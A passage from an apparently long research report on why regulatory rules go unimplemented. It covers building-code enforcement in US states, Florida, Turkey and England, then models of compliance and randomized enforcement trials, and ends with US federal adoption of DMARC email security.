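For example, energy codes before 2012 let officials judge airtightness by eye. In Maryland, which has a strict limit on leakage, 98.5% of visual checks of air-sealing details passed, but only 56.7% of houses passed a test that measures leakage with a fan. In Georgia, which has a lenient limit, 57.5% of visual checks passed and 97.9% of houses passed the fan test. Inspectors relying on visual checks would have approved houses that failed the fan test in Maryland and rejected houses that passed it in Georgia. These errors cancelled out across all 925 houses studied,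 so the overall pass rates were similar, at 78.5% for the visual checks and 76.5% for the fan test.

Insulation has a similar problem. An inspector can read its rating off a label or measure its depth, and 83% of the Georgia ceilings in the first survey had enough of it. Only 11% met the requirement once the researchers accounted for poor fitting. The energy code doesn't explicitly require careful fitting, so an inspector might have had no rule to cite for some of those ceilings.

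The table shows the lowest and highest state pass rates in two surveys, with a training programme in between.

| Item | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, heat loss | 94–100% | 90–100% |
| Ceiling insulation, by rating | 72–95% | 43–96% |
| Ceiling insulation, as fitted | 11–75% | 16–94% |
| Wall insulation, as fitted | 12–65% | 16–68% |
| Efficient lighting | 21–62% | 35–98% |
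| Air leakage of the house | 46–96% | 51–100% |
| Leakage of heating and cooling ducts | 15–77% | 8–88% |

Windows probably comply with the code because they are made in factories. Even in warm areas where the code allowed less efficient windows, most met the limit for colder places. Blanding and colleagues attribute this to market forces. A window arrives finished and labelled, so a builder would have to make an effort to buy a bad one. The quality of insulation depends instead on a crew's work in an afternoon, shortly before somebody covers it.

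*Assessment of Energy Efficiency Achievable from Improved Compliance* (Stellberg, 2013), a review of 45 studies of American energy codes, found that departments put fire and safety rules first when budgets are tight. That is sensible, but it makes inspection weakest for energy rules, and pass rates for wiring or structural strength may be much higher. Homeowners are unlikely to make up for the lack of inspection, because the shortfalls in the first survey cost the average household only $67 to $218 a year, depending on the state.

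Skipping the air-leakage test can also hide a breach of another rule. Houses that leak very little air need mechanical ventilation, and the model code sets the threshold at five air changes an hour under test pressure. A builder who has never tested a house doesn't know which side of the threshold it is on. In Kentucky, where builders could choose a visual check instead, the researchers looked at 23 houses checked that way. About three-quarters were tight enough to need ventilation, but only one had a system that brought in fresh air. The others had bathroom fans, which satisfy the code only with suitable controls and enough airflow.

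### Two years of training in seven states

The Department of Energy also tested whether training would raise compliance. After the first survey, teams in each state spent about two years teaching builders, designers and code officials through classes, online courses, telephone hotlines and "circuit riders", experts who travelled between building departments and sites to give advice. The teams concentrated on the items that had wasted the most money, then surveyed a new set of houses in the same way.

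The second and third columns below show the energy costs that one year's new houses would save annually if their substandard items met the code. The last column shows the change in the modelled energy use of the average new house.

| State | Lost savings, first survey | Lost savings, second survey | Change | Energy use per square foot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (Houston's climate zone) | $4.85 million | $1.24 million | −74% | −8% |
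| Georgia | $4.52 million | $1.75 million | −61% | −8% |
| Pennsylvania | $3.20 million | $3.01 million | −6% | +7% |
| North Carolina | $2.03 million | $2.37 million | +17% | +1% |
| Maryland | $1.54 million | $0.31 million | −80% | −10% |
| Alabama | $1.30 million | $0.98 million | −25% | −4% |
| Kentucky | $1.22 million | $0.93 million | −24% | −6% |
| All seven | $18.65 million | $10.60 million | −43% | |

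Texas and Georgia accounted for 79% of the fall. Energy use dropped by a statistically significant amount in four states: Texas, Georgia, Maryland and Kentucky. Pennsylvania's lost savings fell slightly, but the energy use of its average new house rose by more than the study's threshold for a significant change. The two measures can move in opposite directions because only energy use reflects the parts of a house that do better than the code requires. Pennsylvania's houses still used less energy than the code allowed, but by a smaller margin than before.

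The study had no comparison group of untrained states, and Blanding and colleagues say that measuring how much of the change came from the training was outside its scope. Lighting improved in every state and accounted for $3.1 million of the $8.1 million gain, but LED bulbs were getting cheaper in those years, so many builders would have switched without the training.

Changes in the codes may explain even more. Alabama's first set of houses was built under an older code, but the analysts graded them against a stricter one that the state adopted afterwards. The same seems to be true of Texas, which the analysts graded against the 2015 code even though only one state, apparently Maryland, was using that code when the study began. If so, some of the improvement in Alabama and Texas came from the adoption of a stricter code. Together the two states accounted for 49% of the total fall in lost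 savings. Maryland's code had taken effect just before its first survey, so its builders may have been learning the new rules anyway.

The number of people reached doesn't predict the results either. North Carolina's team recorded about 10,900 contacts, more than all the other teams combined, although 8,000 of these were online and Alabama kept no count. Yet North Carolina's lost savings rose, because ducts and outer walls leaked more than before. Texas recorded 1,850 contacts and had the largest fall in lost savings, measured in dollars.

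Training probably did help with some items. In the first Maryland survey, 18 walls had too thin a layer of insulation on the outside of the frame. The trainers taught the correct combination, and in the second survey every wall of that type complied. In Georgia the share of ceilings that met the requirement as fitted rose from 11% to 60%, mostly because crews fitted the insulation better, which a fall in prices would not explain. A proper test would train builders in a random half of a state's counties and then survey every county. It would also need a larger sample, since the 63 observations of each item support conclusions only about a whole state.

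### Florida after Hurricane Andrew

Hurricanes have tested Florida's houses directly. Hurricane Andrew destroyed 25,000 homes in 1992 and put 11 insurance companies out of business, according to The Journalist's Resource. It also revealed that building practices and code enforcement had been getting worse for 20 years. The state replaced its varied local codes with the Florida Building Code, which was fully enacted in 2001 and is one of the strictest in the country. Seven hurricanes made landfall over the rest of the decade.

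Czajkowski, Simmons and Done compared houses built before and after the code, using insurance records from 2001 to 2010 (*Building for disaster*, 2021). The newer houses suffered 53% less wind damage and were also less likely to have a claim at all. Together, the two effects cut losses by 72%, which implies about 40% fewer claims if the effects multiply.

*Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code* (Simmons, Czajkowski and Done, 2018), the full study, gives 72% as the upper end of its estimates. It puts savings at $6 for each extra dollar of building cost, while the later article reports a range of $2.67 to $7.93 across different samples. Newer houses also have newer roofs, so any such comparison has to separate the effect of the code from the age of the house. Still, 72% is a large difference, and an insurance institute found something similar after Hurricane Charley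 in 2004. Houses built after 1996, when parts of Florida had already tightened their rules, had 60% fewer claims than older houses, and those claims were 42% smaller.

Local departments enforce statewide building codes, and some do it better than others. The Building Code Effectiveness Grading Schedule, which insurers use, rates each community from 1 (best) to 10 on the strength of its code and the quality of its enforcement. Florida requires insurers to offer discounts based on the rating and adds a surcharge to policies in communities that don't take part. Residents of a town with a poor building department therefore pay higher premiums.

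Czajkowski, Simmons and Done (2017), in *Demonstrating the Intensive Benefit to the Local Implementation*, matched these ratings to windstorm losses by ZIP code. Good local ratings reduced losses by 15–25% beyond the 72% reduction from the statewide code. If an older house would lose $100 in a storm, a house built to the statewide code would lose about $28, and one that also had a well-rated local department would lose $21–24, if the percentages multiply.

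Every house in the comparison stood in a state with permits and inspections, so the 15–25% is the difference between better and worse enforcement. Nobody measured Florida with a strict code and no inspectors. The range of enforcement was also narrow, with scores clustered between 3 and 5 according to Verisk, the insurance-data company behind the ratings. The study therefore doesn't show that the text of a code matters far more than its enforcement.

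The 15–25% figure may also overstate the effect of enforcement. The rating combines the strength of the code with its enforcement, so the figure may include some effect of stricter local rules, particularly before 2001. The comparison also treated communities with no rating as badly rated, and towns that don't take part may differ in other ways. Verisk has an interest in showing that its ratings predict losses. However, the same method found a 10–20% reduction in hail losses in Missouri, which makes it less likely that the result is entirely due to chance.

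### Turkey's amnesties

Florida tightened both its code and its enforcement, while Turkey tightened its code and then repeatedly forgave people who had broken it. *After the earthquakes* (Turner, 2024) quotes Mustafa Erdik, an earthquake engineer at Boğaziçi University, as saying that the Turkish code "became decent in 1998", when it came to resemble its American counterpart. Erdik also says that any engineering graduate with a four-year degree can sign off any project, which leaves a gap in the checks. Turkey introduced stricter control of design and construction in response to a 1999 earthquake that killed more than 17,000 people.

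In 2018, shortly before a presidential election, the Turkish government offered to register illegal buildings for a fee. According to the Constitutional Court of Turkey's *Press release concerning the decision finding inadmissible the alleged violation*, the scheme covered buildings put up before 31 December 2017 without a licence or in breach of one. Yildirim (2024), in *Lessons From the 2023 Kahramanmaraş Earthquake*, counts more than ten construction amnesties since 2001. Urban planners told Samson and Yackley, in *Erdoğan under fire as shoddy Turkish building standards exposed by earthquake*, that the 2018 amnesty was broader than many of the others.

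Reuters' *Turkish cities could become 'graveyards' with building amnesty, engineers say* (February 2019) cited data from the responsible ministry showing that 13 million buildings, more than half of the country's stock, broke housing regulations. A property appraiser estimated that about 32% of buildings put up since 2002 did too. These figures don't show how many buildings were dangerous, because the regulations cover licences and plans as well as structural strength. But an apartment block in Istanbul had just collapsed and killed 21 people. Three of its eight floors were illegal, and its owners had been able to register them.

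By the previous December the scheme had raised 16.5 billion lira, or $3.1 billion. Medya News' *Erdoğan makes U-turn on Turkey's construction amnesty* gives the final count as 3,152,000 certificates, 294,166 of them in the provinces that the 2023 earthquakes hit. A certificate of occupancy is supposed to show that an official has checked the building, but owners only had to pay for these, and in many cases nobody measured whether the building could withstand an earthquake.

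On 6 February 2023 two earthquakes struck southern Turkey within hours of each other and killed more than 53,000 people in the country. The engineering evidence points to the age of the buildings at least as strongly as to the amnesty, which many commentators blamed. Binici, Yakut and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of RC buildings after Kahramanmaraş Earthquakes*, found that about 97% of the collapsed buildings dated from before 2000. Turner reports the same finding, but only for the province of Kahramanmaraş and for buildings older than the code revision of the late 1990s. Around 60% of Turkey's housing follows standards from before the 1999 earthquake, according to Yildirim. If the share was the same in the stricken region, an older building there was about 20 times as likely to collapse as a newer one.

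The code and its enforcement therefore seem to have improved a great deal after 1999. But a block from 1985 could have collapsed because the code of its day was weak or because its builder ignored it, so the 97% doesn't show that the older buildings were lawful. *Investigation of Rc Buildings After 6 February 2023, Kahramanmaras, Turkiye Earthquakes* reports that the buildings it covers didn't fully comply with the codes in force when they were built, and lists faults in the steel reinforcement and the materials. Vuran, Serhatoğlu and colleagues (2024), in *Damage observations of RC buildings from 2023 Kahramanmaraş earthquake sequence*, note that Turkish codes had included basic rules for earthquake resistance for 50 years and that builders had often not followed them.

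More than 5,000 buildings built after 2000 also collapsed or needed urgent demolition. They tended to be larger and taller, so each collapse could kill more people. Vuran and colleagues found unsuitable gravel and sand in the concrete of some of them, and blame loose control of design and construction. One of two apparently identical neighbouring blocks collapsed while the other only leaned, and Vuran and colleagues suspect a construction error or a small difference in design. In June 2026, Öncü, Varolgüneş and colleagues reported in *2023 Kahramanmaraş Earthquake Doublet* that some newer buildings didn't match their own designs and that site supervision had been inadequate.

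The code is also partly to blame, because it still allows buildings without beams between the outer columns, a practice engineers had criticised since at least 2006.

The strength of the shaking was another cause. Turkish engineers design ordinary buildings so that they shouldn't collapse even in shaking expected at a site only once in 2,475 years. The earthquakes exceeded that level in parts of several cities. Vuran and colleagues' map shows that the rapid shaking that most affects low buildings exceeded it at only a few recording stations, mostly in Antakya, while the slower shaking that affects taller buildings exceeded it at several stations along the fault. Extreme shaking can explain some of the failures in those places, but it doesn't explain poor concrete or the collapses where the shaking stayed within the design level.

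The 2018 amnesty can't have caused structural faults in buildings that were already standing, but it could have made the disaster worse by removing the threat of demolition, which might have led to repairs, and by teaching builders that the state would forgive the next violation too. Yildirim calls the second effect moral hazard. Measuring the first would require comparing the collapse rate of registered buildings with that of similar buildings nearby, and none of these studies does so. The amnesty came less than five years before the earthquakes, so its effect on new construction in the region was probably small. Its effect in the next earthquake could be larger, because the certificates remain and builders remember the earlier amnesties. President Erdoğan has since turned against the policy.

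### When the builder chooses the inspector

The Turkish government openly waived its own rules, whereas England kept its rules in force. The weakness in England was that developers chose and paid the people who inspected their work. From the 1980s, a developer could use either the local council or a private firm called an approved inspector, so councils competed with private firms for inspection fees.

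On 14 June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. It spread up the outside of the building through combustible cladding fitted during a recent refurbishment. The council's building control department had examined the refurbishment and issued a completion certificate in 2016. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report (2024) found that the department had failed to scrutinise the design and materials properly, and that the surveyor responsible was overworked and inadequately trained. It also found that manufacturers had misled the market about how their products performed in fires, so even a more careful surveyor would have been relying on unreliable documents.

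The inquiry concluded that approved inspectors had a commercial interest in winning and keeping customers, which conflicted with their duty to the public, and that competition had given councils a similar conflict. It recommended that an independent panel consider whether anyone with a commercial interest should do this work. Grenfell is weak evidence against private inspectors, because a council did the inspecting there. It is also hard to say how much of the failure came from competition rather than from a heavy workload and poor training. The argument is still persuasive, since an inspector who refuses a certificate may lose the next job to one who wouldn't, and researchers have tested it more directly in experiments that changed who paid auditors.

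Since October 2023, developers in England have not been able to choose who checks new blocks of flats that are at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. The Building Safety Regulator, a public body, must approve the design before construction starts and the finished building before residents move in. Developers still pay its fees.

The new gate is much harder to pass and much slower. By law, the regulator has 12 weeks to decide on the design of a new building, but during 2025 decisions commonly took more than 30. Developers blamed a shortage of staff and unclear guidance. The regulator said many applications didn't show how the building would comply, a fault that a stricter gate is supposed to find. Both explanations are probably right. In June 2025 the government appointed new leaders and promised more staff and a faster process.

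Delays create safety risks as well as financial costs. Major work on existing towers, including the removal of dangerous cladding, needs the same approval. While an application waits, residents continue to live behind the material that the approval is meant to keep off buildings.

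## Why rules go unimplemented, and how to tell the causes apart

Developers and England's Building Safety Regulator disagree about why approval of tall buildings is slow. The government should hire more staff if the regulator has too few, but if the applications lack evidence, extra staff would only reject them sooner. Every compliance gap raises the same problem, because very different causes can produce the same failure rate.

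Giles (2022), in *Next Generation Compliance*, puts the rate of serious violations at 25% or more for most American environmental rules. Giles, who ran enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from 2009 to 2017, warns against treating every violation as a moral failing. Often nobody decided to break the rule, and the violation resulted from a series of poor choices.

### Why organisations comply at all

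Researchers usually distinguish three motives for compliance. An organisation may comply because doing so costs less than the expected penalty (the calculated motive), because it believes it ought to obey (the normative motive), or because it wants the approval of others (the social motive). It also has to know about the rule and be able to follow it.

Winter and May (2001), in *Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, tested these factors among Danish farmers. They found that awareness of the rules was critical, and that the normative and social motives mattered as much as calculation. May (2004), in *Compliance Motivations*, found that a sense of obligation was also important among homebuilders subject to building codes.

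Managers don't seem to follow penalties closely either. For *Motivating Management*, Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham interviewed managers in the electroplating and chemical industries. Years of inspection and enforcement had influenced them far more than particular penalties had, and smaller firms worried about enforcement much more than large ones. In a survey described in *Building Better Compliance*, the same researchers asked managers about a real penalty in their own state and industry, and only about 40% had heard of it. Managers who knew most about enforcement were no more likely than the others to report improving their compliance.

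Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's 1992 book *Responsive Regulation* proposes an approach based on these mixed motives, in which an inspector starts with advice and moves on to warnings and fines only if the violation continues. An earlier article, *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, lists conditions under which cooperation is worthwhile. For example, firms must care enough about future dealings with the agency to give up a quick gain, and the agency must have suitable sanctions. Winter and May found that coercion by inspectors can backfire but that formal inspection helps up to a point, so a friendly approach isn't always best.

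Escalation also helps diagnose the problem. An owner who repairs a fault after friendly advice probably didn't know about it, while one who waits for the threat of a fine probably knew. An owner who still can't repair it after the threat may need help.

### The Harrington paradox

In 1988, the economist Winston Harrington pointed out that firms complied with EPA rules much of the time, even though the agency rarely pursued violators and imposed penalties that were small compared with the cost of complying.

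Harrington's explanation is that an agency can treat firms differently according to their record. As an invented example, suppose complying costs €10,000 a year. The agency inspects firms in a lenient group once every ten years on average, and moves any violator to a strict group without fining it. It inspects the strict group every other year, fines violators €15,000, and returns compliant firms to the lenient group.

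The expected penalty in the strict group is only €7,500 a year, while complying costs €10,000, so a firm that considered one year at a time would never comply. But a firm that complies in the strict group soon returns to the lenient one. If it then cheats until the next inspection, it complies for about two years in every twelve, at an average cost of about €1,700 a year, compared with €7,500 for cheating all the time. The prospect of lenient treatment therefore produces some compliance that the fines alone wouldn't.

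Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that the model's results depend heavily on the assumption that all firms are identical and that the agency knows their costs. When Cason and Gangadharan (2006) ran the model as a laboratory game, players' compliance changed less sharply than it predicts. *Regulatory dealing* offers another explanation, in which the agency tolerates some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere.

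The paradox may also be smaller than it looks. *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation* (Nyborg and Telle, 2006) found that in Norway, minor violations were common and met with little enforcement, while serious ones carried a credible threat of harsh punishment. That is roughly what the expected-penalty model predicts. The Norwegian records had at first seemed to confirm the paradox, because serious violations were fairly rare even though inspectors visited less than once a year and seldom fined anyone. Nyborg and Telle therefore call the paradox a hypothesis rather than an established fact, which seems right given that website owners, who rarely face penalties, mostly don't comply.

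### Six causes and the evidence for each

**Complying costs more than the expected penalty.** A regulated party in this position knows how to comply but chooses not to, so a credible warning should bring compliance within days or weeks, without training or new tools. If the warning stops being credible, violations should return wherever compliance has a continuing cost.

The best test of this comes from Germany. Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, looked for sites that used Google Analytics but didn't shorten visitors' IP addresses, a step German regulators require. They assigned 4,594 owners at random to receive a letter, an email or nothing, and varied the sender and the message. After about five weeks, 7% of the owners who received nothing had fixed the fault, compared with 30% of those whose message mentioned only visitors' privacy, 43%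 of those told that the fault broke the GDPR, and 50% of those also told about fines. Most repairs came within 7 to 10 days.

Telling owners about the fault therefore accounts for 23 points of the 43-percentage-point difference between uncontacted owners and those warned about fines. The legal argument added 13, and the mention of fines about 7. These shares are approximate because a message about privacy might also make an owner think of legal risk. The messages also included a link to a free checking tool, which nearly half of the owners used. Only 3.5% of the repaired sites had the fault again seven months later, probably because the repair needed almost no upkeep. Maass and colleagues chose the fault partly because owners had no reason to keep it, so the trial provides little evidence about publishers who would lose advertising revenue by complying.

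**The party lacks skill, staff or money.** It tries to comply but fails. It asks for help, completes part of the job and makes mistakes that don't benefit it. Of the 54 owners who told Maass and colleagues why they hadn't fixed the fault, 20 said they didn't know how. Training alone should help these owners.

But training won't help people who lack time or equipment. Harper, Badger and colleagues studied new buildings in New York State in 2010 and 2011 (*Improved Code Enforcement*). The 44 homes in the study met 69% of the energy code's requirements on average, and none met more than 90%. The state's code officials lacked time, expertise and testing equipment, and Harper and colleagues call plans to "increase training" far too narrow. So when a training programme fails, a lack of capacity may still be the cause.

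**The rule is unclear, or the party decides whether it applies.** The signs are that competent lawyers disagree about what the rule requires and that parties claim an implausible number of exemptions. Each party adopts the reading that suits it, so clearer wording should change its conduct even if the penalties stay the same. This may be why many British public bodies said that accessibility repairs to their apps were too heavy a burden.

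Comparing one industry's response to two rules is a good test because the companies are the same. American coal-fired power plants must follow both the Acid Rain Program and New Source Review. Giles reports over 99% compliance with the Acid Rain Program, under which plants measure their emissions continuously. She counts New Source Review among the worst failures. It requires a permit and modern pollution controls when a plant undergoes a major modification, and the owner first judges whether a project qualifies. The cost of those controls probably also explains some of the difference.

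**The people harmed by the failure can't see it.** They don't complain, so the party responsible feels no pressure to fix it. If this is the cause, inspectors will find far more failures than complaints would suggest, as British accessibility officials did. Publishing the inspection results should improve compliance even if the law stays the same.

Something like this happened with American water pollution. In 2008, the rate of serious violations was 60% among smaller permitted dischargers in about 36 states and territories. The EPA and a prominent *New York Times* article publicised the figures, and by 2015 the rate had fallen to 32%. Giles credits the publicity, though it may also have made enforcement seem more likely.

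**A supplier's defaults decide the outcome.** Compliance then varies more between suppliers than among customers of the same supplier, and many sites change on the same day. The customer does nothing, or forwards the regulator's letter to the supplier. Maass and colleagues had to exclude 22 sites that WordPress.com hosted for free, because WordPress.com itself had added the faulty tracker. After one owner contacted WordPress.com, it fixed the problem centrally.

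Many customers don't consider compliance when they choose a supplier. *Privacy Rarely Considered* (2022) reports a survey of 395 people who work on websites. Respondents often chose outside services because they were popular and easy to install. Visitors' privacy played a notable role only in the choice of analytics tools, on which data protection authorities had given explicit guidance.

**Lawmakers postpone, exempt or forgive.** The evidence is moved deadlines, exemptions and amnesties, which are usually public. A regulated party that expects more of them will wait and lobby instead of preparing. If it would have prepared for a firm deadline, its spending on compliance should fall when a delay looks likely and recover when the new date seems certain.

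A compliance gap can also cause a postponement, so a researcher who sees both needs to know which came first. The US Department of Justice postponed its web deadline because it thought many governments weren't ready. Similarly, *Building Better Compliance* notes that regulators sometimes relax enforcement during a recession, perhaps because they expect widespread violations.

### The four regimes

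The table applies these tests to one finding from each regime.

| Regime | Finding | Cause it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web accessibility | British public bodies fixed 79% of the faults that officials reported and later retested | Invisible failure | Fear of the equality regulator |
| Cookie consent | 65% of Shopify's banners met minimum conditions, against 4% of Osano's, according to Nouwens and colleagues | Supplier defaults | Careful owners may choose better suppliers |
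| Data protection | Half of German owners warned about fines fixed a fault within about five weeks, against 30% of those told only about privacy, according to Maass and colleagues | Low expected penalty | Most of the gain over uncontacted owners came from hearing about the fault |
| Building codes | New York code officials lacked time, expertise and equipment, according to Harper and colleagues | Lack of capacity | Officials may give energy rules a low priority |

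The accessibility finding is the strongest evidence that a lack of skill is not the cause, because the owners mostly managed the repairs within months of receiving a letter that listed the faults. It is weaker evidence about motive, because the owners learned from the same letter both what was wrong and that a regulator was watching. The British officials could separate the two effects by leaving any mention of enforcement out of a random half of their letters.

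The New York finding relies partly on what officials said about themselves. They often blamed a lack of time, but Harper and colleagues note that missing records could also embarrass a building department. Lack of capacity still seems the more likely cause, given the missing equipment. A grant for staff and equipment, with no new penalties, would be a fair test of that explanation.

Maass and colleagues excluded public bodies because GDPR fines don't apply to them in Germany. That was reasonable for their purposes, but it ruled out a useful comparison. If town halls and companies had responded equally well to the same letter, fear of a fine couldn't have been the main reason the companies responded.

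### A case that the evidence doesn't decide

The ICO's sweep of Britain's 1,000 most used websites is consistent with two causes. Nearly all the failing sites later passed, but the ICO had both written to their owners and persuaded banner suppliers to change their defaults.

The letters probably caused some of the improvement. The suppliers that the ICO met serve nearly 80% of the top 500 sites. If the same share held for the 585 failing sites, the other 20%, or 117, used a home-made banner or another supplier. Even if all 21 sites that still fail were in this group, 96 of the 117 (82%) improved without help from those suppliers. This estimate is rough because the 80% figure covers the top 500 sites and may not hold for the ones that failed. It also doesn't show what happened at the other 468 sites.

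The timing doesn't settle the question either. In January 2025 the ICO (2025) announced that it had raised concerns with 134 of the top 200 sites (67%) and would check the rest of the top 1,000. If it used the same checks throughout, 451 of the other 800 failed (56%). Before the ICO tested those sites, some owners may have acted on the announcement and some suppliers may have changed their products. Less popular sites may also have complied more often to begin with, since Bouhoula and colleagues found that popular sites ignored refusals more often.

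The dates of the changes could separate the two causes. If a supplier's customers all changed in the same week, including small sites that never received a letter, the new default was responsible. If only the sites that received letters changed, the warning was responsible. Archived copies of the websites may be enough to check this.

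## Which enforcement designs closed gaps

An experiment could have separated the effect of the ICO's letters from that of the banner suppliers' new defaults by applying one remedy to a random selection of regulated parties. Researchers have run such experiments on the German letters about Google Analytics, pollution audits in India and safety inspections in the United States. A cutoff in an American policy on press releases allowed a comparison nearly as good. These studies are better evidence than most of the record on websites and buildings, though only the German one concerns websites.

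### Auditors whom the audited company can't choose

A regulator with too few inspectors can require each company to hire a private auditor. The company usually picks and pays the auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest that arose when English developers chose their building inspectors.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, Gujarat's plants with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times and measures pollutants in waste water and chimney gases. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

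The researchers kept about half of 473 plants on the old system and moved the other half, chosen at random, to a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for the measurements and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
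- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had come close to the colleges' readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also rechecked some plants on the old system, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the colleges' readings exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings, but only 19% of the colleges', were between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean.

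Across all pollutants, auditors on the old system reported about 35% as many violations as the colleges found, while auditors on the new system reported about 86% as many. A false pass was 80% less likely under the new system. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the gain didn't come from more honest firms signing up.

The trial was too small to test the four changes separately. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but this before-and-after comparison wasn't randomized. The changes also seem to depend on each other. For example, random rechecks would do little if a plant could still drop an honest auditor the next year.

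About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants on the new system than at plants in the comparison group. A few very dirty comparison plants account for part of that difference, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the analysis caps the highest 1% of readings. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. A plant that cuts its pollution from five times the limit to three times the limit helps its neighbours a lot but is still in breach, so the reform would look like a failure if judged only by the compliance gap.

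This design addresses violations the regulator can't see, and it fails if the regulator ignores the reports. Gujarat's regulator had cut off the water or power of about 10% of the plants in the year before the trial, so plants had reason to fear an honest reading. About 30% of plants submitted no audit in a given year under either system. The researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves, so a permanent scheme would need another source, such as a levy on the plants.

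### Inspections chosen by lottery

Inspectors can impose penalties as well as gather information. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California had picked at random for a safety inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not picked. Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury compensation costs.

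The same researchers then studied a larger federal programme for workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. According to Arnold Ventures' summary, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, the programme randomly selected workplaces for inspection from a pool of 13,251 between 2001 and 2010. Being selected reduced serious injuries by 3% over that year and the next three, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the study, calls this highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence.

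The 3% understates the effect of an inspection, because inspectors visited only about 80% of the workplaces picked for inspection and also visited 24% of the others within three years. Dividing 3% by the 56-point difference in inspection rates gives an effect of roughly 5% per inspection, though this is imprecise because the visits to the other workplaces generally came later. California's 9% is probably too high, because only large estimates reach statistical significance in a small study, so significant results from small studies tend to be too large.

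Even the lower estimate may justify the cost of inspections. Each one cost the federal agency about $3,400 and prevented 0.8 serious injuries, or about $4,250 per injury, not counting what employers spent on safety. But a 5% improvement won't close a large gap. The effect may be small because injuries have many causes, and an inspector who finds a missing guard rail can't prevent a careless lift the following week.

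Letters to website owners had a much larger effect. In the German trial, half of the owners warned about fines fixed their fault, compared with 7% of those who heard nothing. Each letter named a single fault that the owner could repair cheaply, and the researchers measured the repair itself rather than a later effect. A sweep does much the same for a whole group, and by the end of the ICO's sweep, 96% of the sites that had failed were passing. Sweeps work best on violations that owners don't know about or haven't got around to fixing. They miss anyone who isn't on the regulator's list, and they need a test cheap enough to run on everyone.

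### Press releases about violators

In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which runs the federal inspections, began publicising its larger cases. Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* reports that OSHA sent a press release to local media and trade publications whenever the fines reached $40,000.

That threshold allowed a natural experiment, because a company fined $41,000 has probably behaved much like one fined $39,000, but only the first appears in the local paper. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used the cutoff to study the effect on other workplaces, and found that publicity led them to comply substantially better and have fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections, costing about $714,000 at $3,400 each, to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

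The figure of 210 partly reflects how little an extra inspection changes at other workplaces. OSHA would still need inspectors, since each press release reported violations that an inspection had found. The result also comes from one agency and one fine threshold. Still, a comparison around that threshold is much better evidence than a survey of what managers think would influence them.

Johnson's evidence suggests that employers improved to avoid costly reactions from their workers. Publicity therefore needs an audience that can hurt the violator. The American Economic Association notes that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers might reduce the effect, though Johnson thinks social media could partly replace them. A website's visitors have less power over its owner than employees have over an employer, and few of them would notice a press release about a cookie banner.

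### A security order that federal agencies mostly followed

US federal agencies are the clearest case of a mandated internet standard becoming normal within a few years. In June 2015 the White House told them to move all their public websites to HTTPS, which encrypts the connection between a website and its visitor. On 16 October 2017 the Department of Homeland Security went further with Binding Operational Directive 18-01. *BOD 18-01*, published by the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, gave agencies 120 days to finish the move to HTTPS and turn off outdated encryption, and a year to protect their email against forgery.

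The email part of the directive relies on a standard called DMARC. Email has no built-in check of who sent a message, so a criminal can make one appear to come from a government address. With DMARC, the owner of a domain (a name such as dhs.gov) publishes an instruction telling other mail servers whether to treat messages that fail a check as normal, send them to the junk folder or reject them. The directive required "reject". An agency that publishes only the mildest instruction has a DMARC record but no protection. That is a sensible first step while the agency learns which systems send its mail, but an agency that stops there complies only on paper.

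Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* (2018) reports that Agari, a company that sells email security, found DMARC records on about 18% of federal domains when the order came out. eWEEK's *US Government Enforces DMARC Email Security Reject Policies* gives Agari's counts for the following months. Proofpoint, a competitor, gives a count that began at 20% in *Federal DMARC Adoption Rates Increase Significantly to Address BOD 18-01 Deadline*. Security Today's *Only Two-Thirds of Federal Domains Meet Email Security Deadline* (2018) reports figures from the Global Cyber Alliance, a non-profit. GAO (2020), the audit office of the US Congress, later analysed the department's scans.

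| Date | Measure | Share | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017, order issued | Domains with any DMARC record | 18–20% | Agari, Proofpoint |
| November 2017 | DMARC adoption | 34% | Agari |
| December 2017 | DMARC adoption | 47% | Agari |
| July 2018 | DMARC adoption | 81% | Agari |
| October 2018, deadline | Domains with any DMARC record | 74–85% | Proofpoint, Agari |
| October 2018, deadline | Domains that met the email deadline | 60.5–74% | Proofpoint, Global Cyber Alliance, Agari |
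| May 2019 | Completion of each email and web requirement, across all domains | 83–99% | GAO, from DHS scans |
| May 2019 | Agencies meeting every requirement on every domain | 7% | GAO, from DHS scans |

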